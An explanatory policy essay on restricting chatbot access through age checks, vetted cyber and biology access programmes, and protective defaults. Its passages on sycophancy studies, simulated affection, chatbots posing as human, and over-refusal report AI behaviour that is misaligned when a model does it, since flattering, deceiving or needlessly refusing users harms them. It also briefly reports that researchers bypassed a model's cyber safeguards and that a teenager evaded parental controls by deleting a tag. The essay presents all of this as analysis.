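How much a wrongly excluded person loses depends on what the company still lets them use. An adult without identity documents can still get help with a tax form from ChatGPT's teen version, but might lose their whole account under the GUARD Act's committee text.

The loss is greater for people who can't pay for an alternative. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from a New York business lobby that opposed the state's chatbot bill, argues that restrictions would hurt poorer students who use AI in place of private tutors. The lobby offers no data and has an obvious interest in weak rules, but the difference in price supports its argument. Two hours of tutoring a week at $40 an hour costs $2,880 over a 36-week school year, while students can use the free version of a chatbot.

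Legal advice is similar. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, reported in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or too little with 92 percent of their serious civil legal problems. A chatbot's explanation of an eviction letter is worse than a good lawyer's, but without it these people would usually get no explanation.

### When discrimination law applies

Screening adults for vulnerability raises a legal problem that age limits mostly avoid. A rule that excludes people with a history of psychosis treats them differently because of a disability. A rule that locks accounts when software detects signs of mania may do the same.

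The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 forbids businesses open to the public from using eligibility rules that tend to screen out disabled people, unless the rules are necessary for providing the service. A business may turn away a customer who poses a "direct threat", but only if the threat is to other people. The Act's regulations also allow safety requirements based on actual risks, not speculation or stereotypes. A company could perhaps use that provision to defend a narrow limit, such as one on late-night sessions during an acute episode. A ban on everyone with bipolar disorder would be very hard to defend, because it would rest on a generalisation about a diagnosis.

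It is unclear whether the Americans with Disabilities Act covers chatbots, because American courts disagree about whether it applies to businesses without physical premises. The federal appeals court that covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, ruled against disabled customers of Netflix and eBay in 2015 because those services weren't connected to a physical place. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act is broader. It covers business establishments of every kind and would probably prohibit them from deliberately excluding people with a diagnosis.

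Britain's Equality Act 2010 covers online services. It defines a disability as an impairment with a substantial and long-term effect on a person's everyday activities, and "long-term" usually means at least 12 months. The student who feels like a burden might not qualify after one bad term at university, but probably would with recurring depression. A company generally can't justify refusing someone directly because of a disability, but it can justify treating them worse because of something that results from the disability, such as what they type during an episode, if this is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Preventing suicide is plainly a legitimate aim, but a company that locked accounts would have to defend this as proportionate by explaining why a helpline and a more careful reply weren't enough.

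Both laws can also protect people whom a company wrongly believes to be disabled, so the company can't defend itself by showing that the person it flagged has no disability. Both also require reasonable changes for disabled customers, and in Britain companies must plan these changes in advance. A company whose only age check is a selfie is likely to face a complaint from the blind man. The Equality Act's rules on services don't protect under-18s from age discrimination, so a teen version is lawful in that respect.

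### Credentials compared with advertising

Defenders of age checks can answer much of this well by pointing out that the worst breaches involved copies of documents, and that a well-designed check makes no copies. McConvey (2026) argues in *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web* that the IDScan breach strengthens the case for privacy-preserving digital credentials. Defenders can add that people who object to proving they are over 18 already reveal far more to advertisers every day.

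An anonymous proof that someone is over 18 reveals little in itself. If nine in ten users are adults, it rules out only a tenth of the possible people, while a full date of birth rules out all but about one in 25,000. An advertising company may know a person's location, phone model and recent reading. A subscriber who pays by card has already given the chatbot company a name, so an anonymous proof of age would tell it almost nothing new.

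The reply that advertisers know a great deal about people works less well for someone who uses a free account with a throwaway email address to ask about an abortion. She has tried to avoid being identified. She can block most advertising trackers and still use the chatbot, but if she declines a compulsory age check, she loses some or all of her access.

The reply also defends a kind of check that most people, including ChatGPT's users, aren't offered. Even a provider that advertises privacy may not protect it. Lavermicocca and colleagues cite research that found third-party trackers and advertising identifiers in the apps of "privacy-first" age-check companies, which made those age checks a source of advertising data.

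The comparison supports requiring companies to accept anonymous credentials, but not the document uploads that many now use. For people who can't get a credential, Lavermicocca and colleagues describe one option in which a shop assistant looks at the customer's ID, sells them a ticket with a code on it, and hands the ID back. This works without a phone or camera, but the customer still needs an ID and an open shop.

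## Identity and expertise checks for the most capable models

Before Anthropic or OpenAI lets people use the full hacking or biology skills of its best models, it asks who they are, usually who employs them, and why their work needs those skills. Proof of age alone wouldn't show whether someone plans to break into a hospital's computers. These programmes are the closest thing so far to access based on competence, but the companies built them to protect other people from the user, so most of the reasoning behind them doesn't apply to protecting users who might get hurt themselves.

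### Harm to others

These programmes rest on Mill's harm principle, so objections to paternalism don't apply to them. A hacker may understand what he is doing and choose it freely, but the patients whose records he steals haven't consented.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that the danger depends on the user as well as the model. A request to find a flaw in a program could come from the engineer who has to fix it or from a thief. Skill doesn't distinguish them, because a thief can also be skilled, which makes him more dangerous. The companies therefore look for signs that the work is authorised and that someone is accountable for it, such as a registered business or an employer's permission to run the test.

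A company can also accept far more false positives when the harm would fall on others. As with age prediction, the right cut-off depends on how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Suppose an attack would do $10 million of damage, and a wrongly blocked request wastes $100 of a programmer's time. Blocking makes sense whenever the chance of an attack is above about one in 100,000. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) similarly explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through.

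A suicide is at least as terrible as a $10 million loss, but the case for restricting access is weaker for a suicidal user. Refusing to write an attack withholds what would do the damage, while locking a suicidal man's account may only take away something that helps him.

Evidence that cyber safeguards work is of little use in judging restrictions on vulnerable people. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model. Those tests count a refusal as a success, but to judge a restriction on vulnerable users, researchers would have to find out whether those users were better off afterwards. Requiring users to identify themselves may also deter criminals who fear arrest, but it can't prevent depression and may only stop people from mentioning it.

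### From chosen partners to general release

Anthropic at first withheld its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to members of a programme called Project Glasswing. They included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic wanted to give defenders a "head start" over attackers, according to its *Claude Project Glasswing*. It invited about 150 more organisations in June, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

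On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone under the name Claude Fable 5. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model with some safeguards removed. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in Fable's place when classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy Fable's abilities into a rival. Anthropic found that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

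Suppose a pharmacology student asks Fable 5.1, a later version of Fable 5, to help redesign a drug molecule. Claude Opus 5 will probably answer instead, under the rules in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The student sees a notice, and the conversation stays with Opus unless she switches back. The classifiers also check files and search results, so a document she uploads can trigger the switch even if her question is harmless. Anthropic may also charge her for a request that Fable refused, because it bills for some blocked biology requests to make attacks on its safeguards more expensive.

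Routing sorts requests, so nobody has to show an ID. A user who asks for something else in a new conversation gets the full model again, and even the blocked request usually gets an answer. Mistakes therefore do much less harm than they would if the company sorted people and locked some of them out.

The US government's order of 12 June, by contrast, restricted access by nationality. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so everyone lost access. The order came after Amazon researchers reported bypassing some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. That problem had little to do with foreign nationality, and Anthropic addressed it with a better classifier. The government lifted the order on 30 June.

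### Who can get more

Professionals can apply for fewer restrictions if the safeguards block their work. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three levels, and OpenAI's Daybreak has two. The table also includes the companies' main biology programmes.

| Programme | Who can apply | What approval unlocks | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, responding to attacks, confirming reported flaws | Photo ID and sometimes a selfie; business details for organisations |
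| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised break-in tests and the tools for them | Proof of a security record, staff background checks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Tests of critical systems such as power grids | In-depth review with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some models | For individuals, identity check and a physical security key |
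| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Specialised hacking models, fewer refusals on the newest general models | Stronger verification and access controls |
| OpenAI, biology research access | Vetted organisations | Legitimate biology work on its main models | Details of the organisation and its purpose |
| Anthropic, life sciences programme | A first group of participants, with expansion planned | Professional biology research on Mythos | Vetting in partnership with the US government |

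OpenAI also has GPT-Rosalind, a more specialised biology model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, organisations need approval and a business agreement to use it, not just a subscription. Academic labs have a separate route, but only if they are at American universities.

Approved users still face limits. Anthropic forbids large-scale data destruction, extortion and election interference at every access level, and approval for security work leaves its biology safeguards in place. OpenAI continued to block approved users from stealing passwords or attacking other people's systems, according to *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

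Both companies also watch for misuse after approval. Anthropic normally keeps data from everyone in its security programme, has people review automated warnings, and can narrow or withdraw access at any time. OpenAI more closely monitors accounts it considers higher-risk and refuses a wider range of their hacking requests.

OpenAI checks the identity of some developers whose work doesn't involve hacking or biology. In April 2025 it began requiring organisations that build products on its models to verify themselves with a person's government ID before using certain advanced models. One ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. The check makes it harder for someone whose account OpenAI has closed to return under a new name, but it doesn't test developers' competence.

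### Blocked defenders and large partners

Restrictions meant to stop attackers also hinder the people who defend against them. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits the limits will prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses. In September, OpenAI planned to give Daybreak Blue members access to Astra's advanced hacking skills soon after an initial group of testers. But in late November, Blue members still had the standard safeguards on Astra, and only Red organisations got fewer refusals.

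Approval can be quick for a simple case. AppSec Santa (2026), a newsletter, describes one security researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved within three hours. It also suggests that early approvals went to people with published research or conference talks. This is weak evidence, but Anthropic's written requirements favour similar applicants. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation or similar proof can get Red Team Access only if it has existed for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can show recent work. Anthropic aims to decide such applications in two weeks, but high demand is causing delays. A company that has just found an intruder in its network needs only Defense Access, but the two-day target for approval is still a long wait during an attack.

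Biologists have had fewer options. In August, Anthropic still limited biology and chemistry researchers to its weaker Opus models while it set up a vetting programme with the government. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some scientists doing beneficial work.

The companies have made some of their classifiers more precise. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the newest biology safeguards interrupt harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology 85 percent less often than the originals. Programmers using Claude Code can expect about 60 percent fewer interruptions from the cyber safeguards, partly because Fable is now allowed to look for software flaws. Both figures are relative to earlier safeguards that Anthropic had deliberately made too strict, so they don't show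 how many harmless requests the new ones still block.

Selecting trusted organisations also tends to favour large ones. Many of the first companies to get Mythos Preview were among the richest in the world, and in September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to organisations in the United States. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* argues that the need for approval and the high price widen the gap between organisations with strong security and those without it. OpenAI promised in April to use clear, objective criteria to avoid arbitrary decisions about access. But its current decisions depend partly on how well an applicant can strengthen the wider "cybersecurity ecosystem", which is much easier for Cisco to demonstrate than for a school district's only IT technician.

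Access has become less concentrated since April. TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* reports that about 2,000 organisations and workspaces have joined Daybreak, and that OpenAI is offering defenders $1 billion in credits. Individuals with a paid Claude plan can now apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos.

A small organisation may not need direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos in the background and give customers only the result, such as a suggested repair for a flaw. Customers can't ask the model to write an attack. The school technician could get most of what he needs this way without proving he is an expert.

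### How long the head start lasts

Restricting access to a model gives defenders an advantage only until attackers can get an equally good one elsewhere, such as an open-weight model.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In June 2026 it found Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. Adding the two figures gives defenders roughly ten months from April 2026, or until about February 2027. The estimate is crude because the three-month lag is an average for general ability and could be quite different for hacking.

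If the estimate is about right, a defender outside Glasswing could have waited six of the ten months for direct access, because Anthropic did not add Mythos to its verification programme until 6 October. A two-week review for Red Team Access would take up another twentieth of the period.

Restrictions also achieve little when they cover skills that other models already have. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the flaws Fable 5 had found for the Amazon researchers. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of those flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Blocking such requests on Fable therefore wastes some of honest programmers' time and barely slows an attacker. The case for restriction is much stronger for the smaller set of tasks that only the newest models can do.

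### Minimum ages for Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini

Age rules for ordinary chatbots don't depend on how dangerous the model is. Anthropic requires Claude.ai users to be at least 18, whichever model they use. But it lets other companies build products for minors on Claude if they add safeguards, so a 15-year-old who can't open a Claude account may still use Claude inside a tutoring app.

OpenAI lets people use ChatGPT from age 13 but requires a parent's permission until 18. Individuals must be 18 to apply for Daybreak, so a gifted 16-year-old who looks for software flaws can't join alone.

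Google lets people use Gemini with their own account from age 13, or older in countries that set a higher minimum. In 2025 it began opening Gemini to younger children through Family Link, which lets a parent supervise the child's account and turn Gemini off.

A 12-year-old may be able to use Gemini with a parent's help but is too young for ChatGPT, and a 17-year-old can use both but not Claude.ai. The three chatbots do much the same things, so these differences probably have less to do with risk to the child than with how much responsibility each company is willing to accept.

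### Should vulnerable users go through the same checks?

A company that already verifies security professionals could use the same portal to decide who may have emotionally intense conversations. Users would upload an ID, perhaps with a therapist's letter, and the company would then remove some limits. This would require little new software, and users would go through the check only once.

But no credential certifies that a person isn't vulnerable. A penetration tester, whom organisations pay to try to break into their systems, can show a certificate, a contract and a report from a previous job, while a man whose wife has just left him has no similar way to prove that he will be all right in a few months.

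Professional status is also a poor sign that someone is unlikely to harm themselves. *Suicide among Veterinarians in the United States from 1979 through 2015* (Tomasi et al., 2019) found that suicide accounted for 3.5 times the expected share of deaths among female vets and 2.1 times among male vets. Vets would easily pass an expertise check for questions about dangerous drugs. A chatbot that stopped looking for signs of distress after verifying that a user was a vet would put some vets in danger.

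Monitoring is also harder to justify for distressed people. A security firm can accept that Anthropic keeps records of the firm's tests, since the firm already keeps its own. Someone who confides in a chatbot would lose far more privacy and might confide less as a result. Applying a label like OpenAI's "higher risk" to distressed people would also insult them by treating them as suspects.

However, some features of these programmes are worth copying. Applicants who fail keep the ordinary service and can apply to Anthropic again after seven days. The limits cover particular tasks, and users can see when a weaker model has answered.

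### One model, three kinds of user

The table shows what a sensible provider of one model would give three groups of users: those who have passed no check, those who have proved only that they are adults, and adults whom the provider has also approved for authorised security testing.

| Request | No check | Verified adult | Verified security professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I take lithium. Can I take ibuprofen for my back?" | A clear warning and advice to ask a pharmacist or doctor first | The same | The same |
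| "Write a working attack on our hospital's booking system to prove the flaw is real." | Help with finding and repairing the flaw, but no attack | The same | The attack, if the hospital has authorised the test |
| "My wife has left and I can't see the point of going on. Talk to me as if you were her." | A direct question about suicide, a helpline and continued conversation, but no role-play | The same support now; role-play possible on a calmer evening | The same as for any verified adult |

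No check should affect the medical answer. Ibuprofen can raise blood lithium to a toxic level, and a 16-year-old who takes lithium needs to know this as much as a 60-year-old does. It would be a mistake to route the question to a weaker model just because it mentions drugs. A request to design a new and more toxic compound would be different, but the security professional would still get no more help than anyone else, because approval to test computers is not evidence of a legitimate need in chemistry.

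Age is irrelevant to the request for an attack, since being 40 doesn't show that someone works for the hospital. Professional approval matters only if the user also has permission for this particular test. The provider can't confirm the hospital's permission from the chat alone, so it has to rely partly on what the professional's employer has certified and on records that investigators could check later. Someone without approval still gets help repairing the system, which is most of what a hospital needs.

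For the man whose wife has left, the adult check matters only for the role-play. New York's law will stop a company from simulating a relationship with anyone whose age it hasn't established, and a grown man may reasonably want a conversation that a 14-year-old shouldn't have. But his message suggests that he may be suicidal, so a chatbot that pretends to be his wife could hurt him tonight whatever his age. If he is an approved penetration tester, that shouldn't change the answer. He would still be wise not to send the message from his work account, because the company keeps those conversations and a reviewer may read them.

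## Protecting every user instead of sorting users

The main alternative to setting conditions on access is for a company to make the ordinary version of its chatbot safe enough for a distressed student, a lonely widow or a 14-year-old who lied about her birthday, and to give that version to everyone. For example, a 16-year-old and a 60-year-old who take lithium need the same warning about ibuprofen, so the chatbot can give it without knowing who is asking.

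A chatbot with protective defaults never claims to be human, doesn't say that it loves or misses anyone, and tells users when they seem to be in the wrong. If someone mentions suicide, it asks them about it directly, gives them a helpline and continues the conversation. After several hours of use, it suggests a break. Users can also set their own limits, such as a lock after midnight, and adults can switch off protections they don't want.

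### The case for protective defaults

The argument has four premises:

1. Some features of chatbots harm users of every age and condition.
2. A company can change those features without knowing who anyone is.
3. Changing them for everyone protects people whom a screen would miss.
4. The changes cost other users little.

Hardly anyone disputes that a company can protect users without identity data. For example, it can stop its chatbot from pleading with anyone who wants to leave.

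Screening can fail even when users reveal their age. In a September 2026 test for Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 messages over seven days about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Some said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies but never moved an account to the teen version. If the ordinary version had the teen version's protections, the mistake would have mattered much less. Users would also have no reason to lie about their age or hide an illness, because neither age nor illness would change what they got.

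Protecting everyone also reaches vulnerable adults. Suppose minors are a tenth of all users but a quarter of those who show signs of suicidal planning. Age software that catches 88 percent of minors would extend a protection to 22 percent of the users in danger, while a universal default would reach all of them, about four and a half times as many. But the software would affect only about 13 percent of all users, including the 5 percent of adults it wrongly flags. A universal default would place any burden on everyone, about seven and a half times as many people. It is therefore suited to measures that barely burden ordinary users, such as a helpline, and poorly suited to the two-hour daily limit that California sets for operators that don't check ages.

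Even when the same default protections apply to every user, sexual role-play still requires an age threshold. If users can unlock it by switching off a default, a 14-year-old can do so as easily as an adult, so the company has to leave the feature out or check the age of anyone who asks for it.

### Less flattery

Flattery is a good test of the claim that some features harm all kinds of people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than human advisers did. In one of their experiments, 800 adults discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right, and were about 10 percent less willing to make amends, than those who got one that didn't flatter. The effects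 persisted after the researchers controlled for demographics, personality and familiarity with AI, so a screen for vulnerable users would probably have missed many of the people affected. However, the experiment measured intentions after a single conversation, not whether anyone later apologised.

The results are more encouraging across a larger set of decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people tasks such as choosing investments or dividing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then some talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to one instructed to flatter more, and some to none. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning. Even so, talking to it moved people away from that leaning on average, apparently because it also raised points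 they hadn't considered. Extra flattery weakened this benefit. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers before or during the experiment, and 82 percent expected the chatbot to push people further in the direction they already favoured.

These results are compatible because Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a more honest one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering chatbot with no chatbot. Flattery makes the advice worse, but flattering advice may be better than none, at least for decisions like these. This is a reason to make chatbots less flattering rather than take them away.

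Companies may be reluctant to make their chatbots less flattering. Participants in the quarrel experiments trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. ITIF treats this preference as a reason not to ban flattery, and adds that the word is hard to define, since some people see sycophancy where others see politeness. It would let parents and users choose. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, however, people found the extra-flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Companies probably have little to gain from more flattery, but a company whose chatbot flatters much less than its rivals' could lose customers.

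Some users do value the validation. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who used ChatGPT for accessible emotional support, and others who lost faith in their work when they realised that its praise had been empty. A company may be able to serve both groups. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the replies and found that a warm, human-like style did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A chatbot can therefore be kind to someone who describes a quarrel and still tell them to apologise.

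### Simulated affection

Warmth has other effects when a chatbot acts as if it wants a relationship. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations so that some versions sought closeness through humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, while others were cold and formal.

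At first, people found the closeness-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to four. People who used those versions also felt about six points sadder when conversations ended. They didn't find the chatbot any more helpful, and four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. So a company could reduce simulated affection without making its chatbot less useful to most people.

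Providers shouldn't expect a default style that seeks less closeness to end dependence. In one study, people assigned to discuss emotional subjects scored almost nine points higher on reliance than those assigned to discuss politics, while a closeness-seeking style added less than three points. Confiding in a chatbot seems to affect dependence more than the chatbot's style does, and no reasonable default would stop people from confiding.

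Restricting only companion apps would also miss most of this use. A third of the British participants had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, and most of them had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

#### Honesty about being a machine

A chatbot that claims to be human can deceive users into revealing secrets. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which people revealed more, and felt more supported, when they believed the chatbot was a person. Banning such claims would not harm honest users.

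Constantly reminding users that a chatbot isn't human may help little and could hurt some of them. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who point out that people attached to a chatbot usually know what it is, and that many confide in it because a machine won't judge them. Reminding an isolated person that their only source of comfort isn't human could make them feel more alone. Nobody has shown how often that happens, but the benefits look small, since the plain AI notice that Ibrahim and colleagues tested had no detectable effect. It seems best for chatbots to say they are AI at the start and whenever users ask, but not to interrupt someone in distress with a reminder.

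### Crisis replies

Within weeks, companies can change how a chatbot responds to everyone in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares an August 2025 model with its October replacement on deliberately difficult conversations. The score for handling emotional reliance rose from 0.51 to 0.98, and the score for other mental health conversations rose from 0.27 to 0.93. These scores measure only whether replies met OpenAI's own standards, but the company didn't have to identify vulnerable users to raise them.

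Outside testers have found more mixed results. In November, Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide but consistently missed other mental health conditions common among young people.

For its 2026 assessment of ChatGPT, Common Sense Media asked three psychiatrists to decide in advance which of 390 messages about mental health deserved a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a doctor. They chose 201. Testers sent these from 13-year-olds' accounts before and after the August launch of ChatGPT for Teens:

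| Share of replies that | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Named a hotline when the subject was suicide or self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Offered any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Contained a question | Nearly all | 13% |

The loss of questions is the most worrying change, because a question such as "Have you taken anything?" can reveal an emergency. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model over the same weeks, so the teen settings may not have caused the change. Either way, a version made for a vulnerable group can be worse than what it replaced. Because a default that was good in July may not be good in September, outsiders need to repeat tests like these after every major update.

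### Breaks and limits that users choose

Common Sense Media's testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 messages with the teen version of ChatGPT, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of almost 400 messages spread across several chats. A teenager who opens a new chat for each subject could talk for hours without seeing a reminder, so break reminders should count total time across chats.

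Even a well-timed reminder may lose its effect with repetition. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a trial of on-screen warnings for chatbot users, cites research showing that people pay less attention to a security warning each time they see it. The trial doesn't show whether its own warnings changed behaviour, because participants' tasks and awareness of the risks may also have changed from week to week.

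Studies of phone use provide better evidence. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) describes a six-week experiment with 280 people in which a short wait before an app opened, with a chance to change their minds, cut openings by 57 percent. It also cites a review that found strict lockouts worked better than notifications but often frustrated users. In a trial it cites of smartwatch prompts, the effect faded within two weeks. Someone opening Instagram out of habit may be easier to interrupt than someone halfway through a conversation about a divorce, so a chatbot company should expect a smaller effect until it has run its own trial.

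An interruption should also have a purpose. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) tried slowing readers down with shaking text and random capital letters, but dropped both because they only got in the way. It favored interruptions that return people's attention to their task or their own reasoning. After three hours of use, for instance, a chatbot could ask what the user still wants to finish tonight.

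Limits that people choose for themselves can be much stricter, because they have agreed to them. A good setting would take effect at once when a user tightens it, but only after a delay when they loosen it. Someone who set a midnight lock on Sunday couldn't cancel it at 1 a.m. on Tuesday. Voluntary gambling bans work on the same principle.

### Parental controls

Parental controls depend on the parent setting them up and the child not getting around them. Quiet Hours, which shut a teenager out of ChatGPT at times the parent picks, held up well in Common Sense Media's tests unless the teenager changed the device's time zone. Study Hours were much weaker. ChatGPT put a tag at the start of each message to turn on tutoring, and if the teenager deleted the tag, ChatGPT completed every assignment.

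Alerts to parents were also unreliable. The hour-long conversations that set off no alert were on new accounts. On accounts with weeks of history, testers received four alerts, including one three days after the first serious disclosure. OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its account-linking process, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI told Common Sense Media that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent links an account. Some of the new accounts had been linked for longer than that, so the delay doesn't explain all the failures.

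Low uptake could be a bigger problem than technical failures. Common Sense Media's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* argues that parental controls on social media don't help most families, because people don't understand them or don't use them. Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told American senators in January 2024 that about 400,000 of Snapchat's roughly 20 million American teenage users, or about 2 percent, had linked their accounts to a parent's. If ChatGPT's controls were no more popular, even perfect alerts wouldn't help about 98 percent of its teenage users.

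Common Sense Media wants teenagers kept off ChatGPT until it is safer, but a ban would depend on the same age-checking software that failed to act when testers said they were 13. The group's findings support fixing the ordinary version of ChatGPT at least as strongly as they support a ban.

### What adults would lose

An obvious objection to protective defaults is that they treat adults as children. A 50-year-old novelist may not want a chatbot to soften a murder scene or suggest a break while she is writing the climax. She can switch those defaults off in a few seconds, so they interfere with her very little. The objection is stronger for most people, who never change their settings, because whoever picks the default is in effect choosing for them. But a company has to pick some default, and it is also choosing for users if it picks one that flatters them and keeps them talking.

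A harder objection is that companies may protect users by making the chatbot worse for everyone. A company afraid of lawsuits could add a helpline number to every reply about sadness and refuse any question about medicines. Common Sense Media's psychiatrists judged that none of 30 messages about ADHD called for a crisis resource, but ChatGPT offered one in response to 27 of them. Teenagers who often see helpline numbers they don't need may stop reading them before they do need one. Under age tiers, excessive caution mainly affects teenagers and adults wrongly classified as minors, while a universal default would extend it to all users.

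Caution doesn't have to reduce the quality of replies if a chatbot is cautious only when the conversation calls for it. OpenAI reports that training ChatGPT to consider earlier warning signs improved safe replies by 50 percent in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without its safety summaries. A company could guard against excessive caution by publishing how often its chatbot refuses harmless questions, along with its results on dangerous ones.

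### Four policies, four cases

No default can be right for everyone when the same answer helps one person and hurts another. Burns (2026), in *Should we ban kids from AI chatbots*, quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute as saying that dieting advice could be dangerous for someone recovering from an eating disorder but very useful to a child managing diabetes.

The table compares four policies on that case and three others. The ban excludes minors and anyone the company has labelled vulnerable. Age tiers give minors a stricter version. Adaptation changes the reply according to what the user has written. Protective defaults give everyone the careful version, which adults can loosen. None of the four cases involves intimate role-play, where age matters most and an age limit works best.

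| Case | Ban | Age tiers | Adaptation within the conversation | Protective defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dieting advice for a diabetic child and for someone with an eating disorder | Child loses useful help; undiagnosed adults get through | Child may get too little, an adult with the disorder too much | Best, if they give some context | Safe general advice, but can't tell the two apart |
| Older person with early dementia | Loses everyday help because of a diagnosis | No protection | May notice confusion, but late | Best |
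| Adult with bipolar disorder who is well | Excludes someone who needs no restriction | Right for now, but no help in an episode | Ordinary service, with some chance of noticing an episode | Best, with limits she chooses herself |
| Anonymous user without an account | Excluded unless they prove who they are | Teen version or an age check | Works only within the current chat | Best |

Age is nearly useless for deciding who needs caution with dieting advice. The teen version's extra caution may help a 15-year-old with anorexia but does nothing for a 30-year-old woman with the same illness. The user's own messages are a much better guide. In Common Sense Media's tests, a tester posing as a 13-year-old described purging, near-fainting and a fluttering heartbeat. ChatGPT recognised the danger and refused to name a minimum number of calories. That reply would have been just as right for the 30-year-old.

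A user with an eating disorder could pretend to be diabetic to get a stricter diet. Some people really have both conditions, and a few skip insulin to lose weight, which can kill them. So claiming to be diabetic shouldn't be enough to get such a diet. The chatbot can instead answer the need the person describes. A child with diabetes wants to know how much carbohydrate is in a slice of pizza, and has no use for a starvation diet. A good answer to the child is therefore of very little use to someone who is lying to get one.

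A man of 78 in the early stages of dementia may use a chatbot to keep track of appointments and to find words he has lost. He can still make many of his own decisions, and a ban would take away help that he needs more than most people do. A chatbot might notice that he has asked the same question four times in an afternoon, but someone without dementia might do the same because he didn't like the first answer.

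Defaults protect him before anyone has noticed a problem. The chatbot won't claim to be his late brother, praise a bad investment, or send money without checking the details with him. For him, repeated reminders that he is talking to a machine may also be a kindness, because he may forget. One weakness is that he could turn off a protection without understanding what it does. The company should explain each protection in a sentence and make it easy for him, or a relative he has chosen, to turn it back on.

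A 35-year-old woman with bipolar disorder who has been well for three years needs the same chatbot as anybody else. Excluding her because of her diagnosis would be insulting and probably unlawful in many places. A chatbot that adapted to what users wrote might catch a later episode if she mentioned not sleeping and having enormous plans, but it would also flag many people who were excited about a company they had just started.

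A user who has manic episodes knows more about her illness than the software can detect, so the limits she sets herself are likely to work best. While she is well, she could lock the chatbot between midnight and six and name a friend for it to contact. OpenAI's Trusted Contact is triggered by talk of self-harm, so a spending spree probably wouldn't set it off. Psychiatrists generally diagnose mania only when it has lasted at least a week, so a limit she could cancel after 24 hours would be little use. She might choose a delay of a month before she can loosen a limit, or require her friend's agreement.

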